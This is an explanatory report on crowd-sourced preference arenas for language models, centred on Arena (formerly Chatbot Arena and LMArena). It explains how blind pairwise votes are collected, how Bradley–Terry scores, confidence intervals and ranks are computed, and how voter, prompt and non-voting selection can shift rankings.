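# Crowd-sourced preference arenas for language models: who votes, what votes mean, and how chat and search settings change the verdict

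## What is a preference arena, and what data does it collect?

A preference arena is a public website where visitors put their own questions to two AI models, read both answers without knowing which model wrote which, and vote for the answer they prefer. The operator combines the votes into a ranking, or leaderboard. Most of the models are large language models, which write text in reply to a request (the prompt), but people now also vote on generated images, videos and web pages in much the same way. The best known of these sites is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. This report uses lowercase "arena" for any site of this kind.

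### The course of a battle

Suppose someone needs an email asking a landlord to fix the boiler. They type the request into Arena, which draws two models, sends the request to both, and shows the two emails side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can ask for changes before voting, and the same two models answer again. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) lists four voting options: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The first two are decisive votes, while the other two name no winner. The models' names appear only after the vote. Arena calls the whole exchange a battle. The "both are bad" option was added on 29 April 2023, a few days after the first recorded battles.

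Thousands of strangers will not share one marking scheme, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chatbot Arena*, the founders' account of their method. Voters therefore choose the better of two answers, which needs no scheme, instead of grading each one. The models' names are hidden because a voter who knew that an answer came from a famous model might vote for it for that reason. Conversations sometimes reveal which model is answering, so the founders used a keyword filter to remove those that mention a model or its maker.

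Arena also lets people choose the models, either two at once (Side by Side) or one alone (Direct). According to Arena's *FAQ*, the company collects prompts from both modes for research, but only votes on anonymous models count towards the ranking. Some models compete under code names, so voters may not learn which model they judged even after Arena reveals the names. These are unreleased versions that their developers are testing and may or may not publish.

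The procedure after a vote has changed over the years, and this affects what a vote is about. On the interface LMArena (2025) launched in May 2025, visitors can continue the same chat after voting, but the platform draws two new models. Both receive the winning answer from the previous round as part of the conversation so far. After a tie or both-are-bad vote, each new model instead receives the previous answer from its own side of the screen. A model may therefore have to improve on an email that another model wrote. LMArena counts every such vote. About 70% of votes were the first in their session, and the longest session had 118 votes.

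Text carried over from earlier rounds affects later votes. When LMArena compared scores from first votes alone with scores from all votes, including the later rounds lowered the scores of all of Google's Gemini models and raised the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Gemini models did better in later rounds if the previous winner was also a Gemini model. A later vote therefore partly reflects how well a model continues another model's work.

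In 2024, Chiang and colleagues deliberately offered no preset prompts, to get a wide variety of real requests. Arena's home page now suggests starter tasks, including a landing page, a dashboard and a browser game.

### Why not use a test with an answer key?

Since before 2023, developers have usually tested language models with benchmarks, which are fixed lists of questions with known answers, such as the multiple-choice questions of MMLU or the math problems of GSM-8K. Benchmarks are cheap to run, and anyone can rerun one to check the result.

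Chiang and colleagues compare arenas with other tests by whether the questions are fixed or keep arriving, and whether the grade depends on a correct answer or on somebody's preference.

| | Graded against a correct answer | Graded by preference |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | MMLU, GSM-8K | MT-Bench, where a language model can stand in for the human judge |
| New questions | Weekly programming contests such as Codeforces | Chatbot Arena |

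New questions help guard against contamination. Once a benchmark is public, its questions can end up in the text that developers train on, and a high score may then reflect memory. Arena visitors keep writing new questions. In June 2025, LMArena reported that around 70% of prompts each month were fresh and concluded that no model could predict what it would face. That conclusion is stronger than the figure supports, since about 30% of prompts were not fresh. LMArena also shares some of its data with developers.

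The case for collecting preferences is that many requests have no single correct answer. Some emails to a landlord are better than others, for example, and the tenant who asked for one is best placed to judge. The tenant knows whether last month's request went unanswered and how annoyed they want to sound, while a hired grader would have to guess both from a one-line prompt. In Arena, the person who writes the prompt also votes, which is perhaps the strongest argument for the design. LMArena adds that its voters are unpaid and can skip any vote they feel unsure about, so the votes come from real interest. That is plausible, but an unpaid voter also has little reason to spend five minutes checking whether a date in an answer is right.

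A drawback of preference arenas is that nobody can mark a vote right or wrong. Chiang and colleagues asked Berkeley graduate students to judge 160 battles again, blind and with a search engine, spending three to five minutes on each. Two of these experts disagreed in about 10% of cases in one group of battles and 21% in the other, mostly because the prompt had no single right answer. Prompts that split experts like this are ordinary in an arena, though they would be faulty questions on a benchmark.

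Arena results are also harder to compare across models than benchmark scores. Every model that takes a benchmark answers the same questions, but in an arena, different pairs of models almost never get the same prompt, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes in describing one of the public datasets. Two models may each win 60% of their battles on entirely different questions against entirely different opponents. Arena needs a statistical model, the Bradley–Terry model, to put them on one scale.

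### From student project to company

Chatbot Arena's first operator was LMSYS, a research collective that also built the chatbot Vicuna. Three months after the launch, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) reported about 53,000 votes on 22 models, from 19,000 network addresses. By January 2024 Chiang and colleagues, who were at Berkeley, Stanford and the University of California, San Diego, had some 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users. That September the project moved to its own site, lmarena.ai. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) presented the move as a way to give the project more independence.

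In the spring of 2025 the team announced that it would turn the project into a company, and it raised $100 million. According to Arena's own announcements, it had collected more than 3 million votes by April 2025, launched a paid evaluation service for developers and businesses that September, and raised another $150 million in January 2026. It took its present name on 28 January 2026, when it reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. In October 2026, HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported that Arena was valued at $3.1 billion and was expanding its work from preference votes to factual accuracy and agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps.

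For the present scale the best source is Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*, a note that Arena's chief executive published in June 2026. He gives more than 700 million conversations, 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors. (Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, wrote on the same day that users had submitted more than 10 million comparisons. Arena's own figure is the better one to use.)

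The 82 million votes cover all of Arena's sections, so the total doesn't show how many votes the general chat ranking is based on. LMArena's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* likewise includes images and video alongside text and search in its tally of 50 million votes since May 2025. Arena collects only about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because Direct mode has no voting. Most battles must also have ended without a vote, since by April 2025 the platform had shown visitors tens of millions of battles but collected only 3 million votes.

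### What a record holds

Before using the site, visitors accept terms that let the operator publish their data. The first release, in July 2023, had 33,000 conversations with their votes. In May 2024, LMSYS (2024) released over 55,000 more for a contest to predict which answer a person would prefer, with $100,000 in prizes. The largest set is the August 2024 battle log, which LMSYS released so that outsiders could recompute its ranking. Chen and colleagues later analysed this log.

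| Release | Size | Text of the conversations | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First conversation set, July 2023 | 33,000 conversations | Yes | LMSYS |
| Contest set, May 2024 | Over 55,000 conversations | Yes | LMSYS |
| Battle log, August 2024 | 1,799,991 battles | No | Chen and colleagues |
| 100k preference set, promised in 2024 | Over 100,000 votes | Yes | Chiang and colleagues |
| 140k preference set, July 2025 | About 140,000 conversations | Yes | LMArena |

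Another public dataset comes from Search Arena, the section for models that retrieve live web pages while they answer. In 2026 Arena also published the full history of its leaderboards, which includes every past score but not the votes used to calculate them.

In the August 2024 log, the battle over the landlord's email would be one row with the names of the two models, the vote, the time, the language of the prompt and the number of turns. The row would also give the length of the prompt and of each answer in tokens (the word fragments that models process). Flags would mark whether the conversation involved code or mathematics and whether a model refused to answer. Seven more tags would describe the prompt's difficulty, such as whether it called for creativity or specialist knowledge. The log would not include the request or either email, so a researcher could see that the longer answer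 won but could not judge whether it was any good.

The row would also include an identifier for the voter, which LMSYS derived from the network address and then scrambled. Chen and colleagues use it to follow the same voter over months. The identifier is imprecise because a household or university office that shares one address appears as a single voter, while someone who votes from home and from a phone appears as two.

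In the 140k set, LMArena included both conversations in full, any earlier rounds, and counts of formatting features such as headings and lists. Its published list of key fields has an identifier for the session but none for the person, so researchers can't tell whether a voter came back. The log shows when voters returned, but it doesn't include what they asked.

Some fields in the data are labels assigned by a language model rather than direct observations. LMSYS used a model to assign the seven difficulty tags, and LMArena does the same for its prompt categories. When LMArena replaced its labelling model, the share of prompts in the "instruction following" category dropped sharply. LMArena attributes most of the drop to the new labeller being stricter, so someone charting the category over time could mistake the drop for a change in users' habits.

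No release contains the reasons for votes, because voters only click one of four buttons. A vote for the shorter email might mean that the voter liked its tone, or that the longer one got the date of the breakdown wrong. The releases also leave out battles that people abandoned without voting. Voters were good judges because they knew what their prompts were for, but that knowledge isn't recorded either, so a researcher who reads the 140k set has to guess about the landlord, as a hired grader would.

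The 1.8 million battles in the public log are about 2% of the votes Arena had collected by June 2026, and all of them date from before mid-August 2024. Arena says in its current FAQ that it does not release full conversation logs, for privacy and methodological reasons, although the 2025 dataset did contain whole conversations.

### Who uses the rankings

Developers often test models on arenas before the public knows the models exist. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on Arena under the code name "summit", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, and Google's image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image appeared there as "Nano Banana". A developer can try several versions of a model and see which one voters prefer. Arena also shares some of its data with the companies whose models it ranks, and makes money by selling them more detailed evaluations.

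The votes are also valuable as training data, because developers train models on human judgments of which answer is better, and these are expensive to buy. When LMSYS released its first dataset in 2023, it cited an estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2 alone and had not released the data.

Buyers use the leaderboard to choose among products, as Chen and colleagues note, and journalists use it to track which models are ahead. Sherwood News' *AI leaderboard maker LMArena hits $1.7 billion valuation* recommends it to anyone who wants to know "who's up and who's down" among AI models. Both groups usually see only a ranked list of model names with a number beside each, without the prompts or answers.

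## How do votes become scores and ranks?

On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models for general chat in its Text Arena section, using 9,241,799 votes. Those models form 90,951 pairs, with an average of about 100 votes per pair. Many pairs have no votes because Arena retired one model before the other existed, so the ranking can't be built just by looking up which model won each pairing.

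Models face different opponents, so a fair score has to account for how strong those opponents were, which a plain win rate does not. A model that won 60% of its battles in 2023 did so against much weaker models than one that wins 60% today. The opponents' own scores also depend on the models they faced.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Arena solves this with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a single score. If A has the score a and B has the score b, then

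P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Two models with equal scores each win half the time, and A's chance approaches 100% as a rises further above b.

The formula is easier to follow in odds. A win rate of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33, and a win rate of 60% means odds of 1.5. The formula gives the odds that A beats B as e^(a − b), so adding score differences multiplies the odds. If A beats B in 70% of votes and B beats C in 60%, the odds that A beats C are 2.33 × 1.5 = 3.5, or a win rate of about 78%, even if voters have never compared A and C directly.

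Arena stretches these scores to look like chess ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

Scores from the first formula must be multiplied by about 173.7 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10). In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil describe the conversion as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, which is correct only for scores already expressed as powers of ten. They rightly call the step cosmetic. Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so the level of a score means nothing by itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1,124 in the example on the page for *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's ranking software, while the leaders on LMArena's website in November 2026 were above 1,500. Those two numbers don't show how far the models had improved.

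| Lead in points | Chance of winning a decisive vote | Head-to-head votes needed to tell the lead from equality |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | about 18,600 |
| 10 | 51.4% | about 4,600 |
| 20 | 52.9% | about 1,200 |
| 50 | 57.1% | about 190 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 50 |

The last column uses the ordinary margin of error for a percentage. With n votes between two nearly equal models, the margin is 1.96 × 0.5/√n, which falls to 1.4 percentage points at about 4,600 votes. Even with that many votes, a true 10-point lead would go undetected by chance about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 9,500 votes. In November 2026, two Google models topped Text Arena, with Gemini 4 Carbon 7 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. That lead corresponds to winning 51% of the votes between them.

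### Fitting the scores

Arena finds the scores by maximum likelihood. Any set of scores implies a probability for each vote, and multiplying these gives the probability of all the votes together. Arena adjusts the scores until this probability is as high as possible. The calculation is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each battle becomes a row in which one model has the value 1, its opponent has −1 and all the others have 0. The regression fits one coefficient for each model, and that coefficient is the model's score.

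At the best fit, every model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives the equations that imply this. Predictions for particular pairs can still be wrong. Suppose each pair among models A, B and C has 100 votes. A beats B in 70 and B beats C in 60, which implies that A should beat C in about 78, but A wins only 70. No three scores can reproduce all these results, so the fit predicts about 67 wins for A over B, 57 for B over C and 73 for A over C. A's predicted total matches its actual total of 140, but the prediction for each of its two pairs is off by about three votes.

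The compromise depends on how often each pair meets. If A and C met 1,000 times instead of 100, an unweighted fit would move towards that one result and cut A's lead over C from 172 points to 151, even though A still won 70% of the time. Chiang and colleagues therefore divide each vote's weight by the probability that the platform would draw that pair, so that every pair counts equally. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists an improved version of this reweighting in July 2025, meant to treat new and retired models fairly even though they have fewer votes.

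### Ties

The Bradley–Terry formula has only two outcomes, so Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss for each model. On Text Arena's default ranking, a 100-point lead predicts that the higher-ranked model's wins plus half of the ties will equal 64% of the votes. If a quarter of the votes are ties, which is roughly the share for the leading models, the same lead means winning about 69% of the votes that aren't ties. The percentages in the table above apply directly only to a ranking without ties.

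Arena also publishes a ranking with ties removed, where the gaps between models are wider. In November 2026 the top model was 249 points ahead of one of Meta's old Llama 3 models on the default ranking and 356 points ahead on that one. The order hardly changes near the top, but anyone who turns a gap into a win rate needs to know which ranking it came from.

Counting ties as half wins also discards information. Two models that tied 100 times would look the same as two that each won 50 of their 100 battles. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) consider alternatives that predict ties separately. In one, the Rao–Kupper model, a voter names a winner only if the difference between the answers exceeds a threshold.

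### Why Arena stopped using Elo ratings

Until December 2023, the platform used Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess. Elo has the same formula for the chance of winning, but it updates the ratings after every game instead of fitting all the games together:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K controls how far one battle can move a rating. If models A and B both start at 1,000 with K set to 32, and A wins the first battle and B wins the second, B finishes about 3 points ahead. If the order is reversed, A finishes ahead. In *Blog posts*, bryanyzhu recounts a demonstration in which Arena recalculated its ratings with the real battles in reverse order, and the ratings shifted substantially.

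Chess players improve and decline, so it makes sense to give their recent games more weight. When Chiang and colleagues announced the switch to Bradley–Terry, they pointed out that most language models do not change after release. Arena also has its whole history of battles, so it does not need a method that processes one game at a time.

They had already tried to fix Elo. First they looked for a value of K that would keep ratings steady while letting new models rise quickly. Then they shuffled the battles 1,000 times and combined the ratings from all the shuffles. This made the scores stable, but the confidence intervals were too wide because they still reflected how much individual Elo runs varied. The Bradley–Terry fit gave almost the same ranking with better intervals.

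Liu and colleagues explain why the rankings were so similar. An Elo update is one small step of the maximum-likelihood calculation, based on a single vote. Elo ratings rarely settle, because each new vote moves them again. The full maximum-likelihood fit has at most one best solution once one model's score is fixed, so two people who run it on the same votes get the same answer. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil see the constant movement of Elo-type scores as a benefit as well as a drawback, because it lets the scores track a competitor whose ability really is changing.

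The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a comparison of rating systems in which researchers found that Bradley–Terry could be accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across models. Otherwise, a new model could look stronger than it was. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, gave the most consistent results. The warning about new models is fair for anyone who reads the score alone. Arena's leaderboard policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model gets a place, but a score based on 1,000 votes still has a margin of about 20 points either way.

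### Assumptions behind the scores

A single score treats a model as equally strong at all times and on all prompts. It also cannot represent cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The first problem Arena met was a model that changed but kept its name. OpenAI updated GPT-4 in June 2023, and Arena pooled votes on the old and new versions until Chiang and colleagues separated them. The March version then scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152.

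They considered three explanations. Arena's users might have changed over the summer, the March version might have gained from never facing later models, or people might really have preferred it. To test these, they put the March version back on the site. It was still doing well after 1,000 new votes, which counts against the first two explanations. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost no points after a similar update.

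Ameli and colleagues explain that the comparisons must also connect all the models, directly or through shared opponents. If one group of models had only faced each other, adding 500 points to all of their scores would not change any prediction about the recorded battles. Battles involving retired models provide many of the links between old and new models, and Arena keeps those battles in the calculation after removing the retired models from the list. A model that had never lost would cause a related problem, because raising its score would always improve the fit. Angelopoulos and colleagues include an optional penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single finite solution.

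Finally, the choice of battles must not depend on unrecorded outcomes. Arena can draw a pair more often because of its past votes, since those votes are in the data and the weights can correct for the choice. But if visitors tended to leave without voting when a famous model gave a poor answer, that model's score would be too high, and reweighting could not correct it because the missing votes would not be in the data.

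### Confidence intervals

Arena shows a 95% confidence interval beside each score. If Arena repeated the whole vote collection many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the score that unlimited votes would give.

For a long time the platform calculated these intervals by bootstrapping. It repeatedly drew a new set of votes at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and refitted the scores. The spread of the results showed how uncertain each score was. In their 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues compared this with a direct formula, the "sandwich" estimator, and found the two almost identical. They chose the formula because its intervals were slightly narrower in large samples. According to Arena's changelog, though, the leaderboard used the bootstrap until July 2025, when it switched to a formula of this general kind, which needs much less computation. The new reweighting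 took effect at the same time and made the intervals wider.

In the Arena-Rank example, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a score of 1,124.07 and a variance of 10.85. The square root of the variance is 3.29, and 1.96 times that is 6.5, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1,117.6 to 1,130.5.

More votes narrow the interval, but halving it takes about four times as many. In a Text Arena table from November 2026, Arena gives a margin of ±10 points for a model with 4,273 votes, ±5 for one with 20,779 and ±3 for one with 84,375.

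The sandwich formula remains valid when the Bradley–Terry model is only roughly right, but the interval then describes the model's best fit to the votes. In the example of A, B and C, it would show how precisely the votes determine the predictions of 67, 57 and 73, but not that A actually won only 70 times against C. The intervals also leave out other errors that more votes can't fix. If voters favour long answers, for instance, extra votes make the score more precise but don't remove the effect of that preference. The calculation also treats votes as independent, although one session can supply dozens of them. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the printed margin.

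### Choosing informative pairs

Precise scores take many votes, so it matters which battles the platform runs. A battle between the best and worst models adds little information because almost everyone can guess the result. The same is true of the 10,000th battle between two models with a well-established win rate.

Chiang and colleagues designed an adaptive sampling rule to choose which pairs of models voters compare. The rule estimates how much one more vote would shrink each pair's margin of error, and the platform draws pairs in proportion to that reduction. If one evenly matched pair has 100 votes and another has 1,000, an extra vote shrinks the first pair's margin about 31 times as much, so that pair would come up about 31 times as often. Among pairs with the same number of votes, evenly matched ones come up more often than lopsided ones because their results are harder to predict.

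In a simulation based on 213,576 real votes, adaptive sampling needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates of all pairs to a set precision, while random sampling needed 6,800. To estimate the scores, adaptive sampling needed 16,400 votes and random sampling needed 17,200. Adaptive sampling therefore saves about 35% of the votes for win rates, but only about 5% for the scores that the leaderboard reports. Arena's current policy is closer to equal chances of selection for all public models, with adjustments.

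### From scores to ranks

In November 2025, LMArena began reporting two kinds of rank. The raw rank is a model's position when models are sorted by score. The rank spread shows the best and worst positions that the confidence intervals allow. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the lower end of its own.

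In the November 2026 table, the top model scored 1,526 ± 10, an interval of 1,516 to 1,536. Its rank spread was 1 to 3. The upper end was 1 because no other model's interval lay wholly above its own. The lower end was 3 because the second and third models' intervals, which reached 1,527 and 1,517, overlapped it, while the fourth model's stopped at 1,513.

Before the change, the leaderboard showed only each model's best possible rank, which helped models with few votes. In the same table, for example, a Moonshot model and an OpenAI model both scored 1,485, but the Moonshot model had 3,995 votes and a rank spread of 9 to 50, while the OpenAI model had 43,925 votes and a spread of 13 to 34. The old method would have put the Moonshot model four places higher only because its score was less certain.

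LMArena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. This rule produces too many ties. The first model's spread is 1 to 3 and the fourth's is 3 to 10, so they count as tied, even though the first model's score interval lies entirely above the fourth's. Two scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. If each score has a margin of ±5 and their errors are independent, the margin on the gap between them is about 7 points, so a gap of 8 would be significant at the usual 95% level.

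Ranks can also err in the other direction. Of 427 separate 95% intervals, about 21 can be expected to miss the true score, and any of those misses can distort a rank. Chiang and colleagues noted that a strict guarantee about ranks requires wider intervals that are all correct at once, but the Arena-Rank example calculates each interval separately.

### The Arena-Rank code

LMArena calculates its leaderboards with Arena-Rank, an open-source Python package it released under the Apache 2.0 licence after the older code had gone unmaintained. The package fits the Bradley–Terry model, reweights the battles and calculates the intervals by formula. LMArena reports that it runs more than 30 times as fast as the older code, partly because it no longer needs the bootstrap and partly because it uses JAX, a library for fast numerical computing. A user can download the 140k preference set and print a ranking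 with about a dozen lines of code. The package also works for other contests, and LMArena supplies examples from basketball and video games.

Arena can add terms to the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate effects other than the models' strength. It does this for style control, which adjusts for length and formatting. It did so again in May 2026, when it began to count votes from direct chats. Since March it had been turning 10% of those chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. In these battles, voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias, so the fit now estimates both along with the scores.

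The package starts from a list of battles that Arena has already filtered to remove duplicates, conversations that reveal a model's identity, and suspicious votes. In July 2025, removing duplicates alone filtered out around 10% of votes. The company says on its policy page that anyone can audit the leaderboard with public data. Because so few of the votes are public, an outsider can check the calculation on the 2025 data but cannot recompute the November 2026 ranking.

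## Whose prompts and whose votes are in the data?

The votes in an Arena score depend on who visits the site, what they choose to ask, and which conversations end in a vote. Any of these kinds of selection can reverse the order of two models, even if every vote is sincere and nobody tries to manipulate the result.

### Who visits

Suppose 80% of voters are programmers, who prefer model A to model B in 60% of battles, and 20% are teachers, who prefer A in only 30%. A wins 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54% of the votes and leads by 28 Elo points. If half the voters were teachers, A would win 45% and trail by 35 Elo points, even though the models and each group's preferences stayed the same. B leads whenever programmers make up less than two-thirds of the voters.

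Nobody can do this calculation for Arena's real voters, because the public data don't include age, occupation or country. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, but this wasn't based on a survey, and the site's audience has grown enormously since.

Prompt language is the best available clue to where users are, though many people outside English-speaking countries write prompts in English. Up to January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of the platform, tracked the mix by month and found that prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Arena's own decisions also seem to affect who takes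 part, since Chinese jumped to 16.4% in March 2024, the month Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and was back at 6.2% by January 2025.

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) fitted separate rankings for different languages and language families in the 140k preference set. The top five models overall moved by 5 to 14 places on average from one language family to another. Grok 4, one of those five, came last of 52 models in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew. Some of this movement is probably chance, because the comparison includes groups with as few as 50 votes, fewer than the number of models being ranked.

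Frequent voters also have more influence than occasional ones, because the leaderboard is based on votes rather than voters. In the August 2024 log, Chen and colleagues found that the most active 1% of voter identifiers cast 22% of the votes on models whose versions were fixed. These voters cast several dozen votes each on average, compared with two or three for everyone else. Excluding them made little difference to the rise in strictness over time that the study examined, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether it would change the ranking.

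A few heavy voters are clearly not evaluating anything. Chiang and colleagues identified 25 by hand who had typed "hi" a hundred times or entered garbled text, and tried to detect them by comparing their votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. At the stricter of two settings, the test flagged 14 users in a group of 50 that included these 25. Thirteen of the flags were correct, but the test missed 12 of the 25, partly because such users sometimes behave normally.

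All of this work identifies voters by network address, which several people can share, so researchers can't count the voters or give each person equal weight. Outsiders can't look up a voter's country either, because LMSYS released the addresses only in scrambled form. The 140k set has no voter identifier, so Moondra and colleagues treat every vote as a separate user. The share of users they report as "covered" by a small collection of rankings is therefore a share of votes.

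### What visitors ask

Changing the mix of prompts can reverse a ranking even if the voters stay the same. Suppose model A beats model B in 65% of battles about programming and 45% of the rest. If 30% of the prompts are about programming, A wins 51% of battles overall and leads by 7 Elo points. If only 10% are, A wins 47% and trails by 21 points.

Chiang and colleagues had a language model sort Arena's prompts into topics and found 600 clusters, the largest holding only 1% of the prompts, which they took as evidence of diversity. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, grouped the prompts in the 140k set similarly, then combined the small clusters into larger categories. Programming and software development made up about 30% of all prompts. The two findings are compatible because a question about a database query and one about a browser game fall into separate small clusters,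 even though both probably come from someone who writes code.

One model's lead over another can vary greatly by topic. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topic clusters, using another GPT-4 model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python and 53% on film recommendations. On Arena's scale, those results would be leads of 585 and 23 points. Thirty prompts is a small sample, and a GPT-4 judge may favour GPT-4's answers, but neither problem alone is likely to explain such a large difference.

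Jung and colleagues ranked models across the whole dataset by their win rates within each category, then compared each ranking with the overall one using a rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance and for servers and storage, 0.70 for web design and 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. The overall ranking would have been a poor guide for someone who mainly wants help with spreadsheets.

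Arena's rules and audience also limit which prompts appear in the data. Singh and colleagues note that prompts cannot exceed 12,000 characters, which rules out requests to summarise a long contract. They also repeat the observation that the 33,000 conversations released in 2023 contain dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

### Greetings and test questions

Many people start by typing "hello". To deal with this, the operators kept at most 25 copies of each of the roughly 1,000 most common prompts, which were mostly greetings in various languages. This removed 8.6% of the votes, according to LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024).

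Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 bare greetings in the 140k set. Voters named a winner in 79% of them, choices the researchers regard as arbitrary. If voters do pick between two greetings more or less at random, their votes narrow the gaps between models' scores. With 10% of votes decided by coin toss, a true lead of 100 points shrinks to about 90. Some voters may instead have preferred the friendlier reply. Their votes would then reflect a real preference, but would count as much as votes on a hard programming problem.

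Other visitors come to test the models. Jung and colleagues found 205 versions of a question asking how many r's are in "strawberry", which had become a popular way to expose language models' mistakes. Small differences in wording make such repeats harder to filter out.

Arena and its critics report similar amounts of prompt repetition, though they describe it differently. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and reports that about 75% of each day's prompts differed significantly from every prompt on earlier days. Singh and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI developer Cohere, analyzed 197,217 single-question conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates cut these by 20% on average and by 26.5% in the worst month. These were raw prompts, so the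 share of duplicates in the votes behind the leaderboard would have been lower.

The main disagreement is about whether a quarter is a lot. It may not be for people reading the leaderboard, since most votes still concern new questions. But repeated prompts help developers who want to prepare, and 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts reappeared word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies.

### Which conversations end in a vote

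In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people each compare models A and B, and 600 prefer A. A's answers tend to resolve people's questions, so they copy what they need and leave. Only 10% of those who prefer A stay to vote, compared with 20% of the 400 who prefer B. A gets 60 votes and B gets 80, so Arena would put B 50 points ahead. If everyone had voted, A would be 70 points ahead.

Most conversations end without a vote. Felicis, a venture capital firm that invested in Arena in January 2026, said users cast over 4 million votes a month. At about the same time, Mexico Business News' *LMArena Hits US$1.7 Billion Valuation After Series A Round* reported around 60 million conversations a month, or about 15 for every vote. Direct mode again accounts for part of the gap.

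A low voting rate biases the scores if the rate depends on which model gave the better answer, as in the example. If people voted 7% of the time no matter which answer they preferred, the scores would be less precise but still right on average. The public data leave out abandoned battles, so they can't be used to check whether the rate depends on the better model. Arena could publish the share of each model's battles that end in a vote, which would at least show whether some models' battles go unjudged more often than others'.

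Answer length probably also affects which prompts get votes. People can judge a joke in seconds, but comparing two long reports takes work, and visitors, who don't have to vote, may not bother. Votes would then over-represent prompts whose answers are quick to judge.

### Studies that recruit their voters

Two large studies paid people to compare models and recorded who those people were. Both recruited them through Prolific, a company that finds participants for research.

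Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. The UK and US samples approximately matched the census by age, ethnicity and gender, and the researchers set quotas elsewhere so that no region dominated. Each participant filled in a survey and then held up to six conversations. The researchers asked for two about anything, two about the participant's values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the first message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

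In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) present a larger study called HUMAINE. They work at Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that recruited samples matter. Their 23,404 participants in the UK and US chose their own topics, exchanged at least three messages with two unnamed models, and then picked an overall winner or declared a tie. Participants also compared the models on four narrower qualities, such as communication style.

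| | Arena | PRISM | HUMAINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Anyone who visits | 1,500 paid participants | 23,404 paid participants |
| Known about each voter | At most a scrambled network address | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, country and more | Age, ethnicity, politics, country |
| Models compared | 427 in Text Arena, November 2026 | 21 | 28 |
| Choice of topic | Free | Two-thirds steered towards values or controversy | Free |
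| Adjustment to a population | None | Quotas during recruitment | Census weights after the votes |

Petrova and colleagues recruited similar numbers from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or politics within each country. Equal numbers give small groups enough votes to analyse, but the pooled result then over-represents them. The researchers corrected this by post-stratification, which means weighting each group by its share of the real population. Their version of the Bradley–Terry model gives each language model a baseline score plus an adjustment for every group, and then calculates

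population score = baseline + (age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + politics adjustment) / √3

Each adjustment is an average over the groups, weighted by their census shares. Suppose a model's age adjustment is +0.3 for the youngest voters, 0 for the middle group and −0.3 for the oldest, and these groups are 25%, 35% and 40% of adults. Its average age adjustment is 0.075 − 0.12 = −0.045, so its score is slightly lower than it would be if the groups were weighted equally. Dividing by √3 keeps the three sets of adjustments combined from having more influence than one set would have alone.

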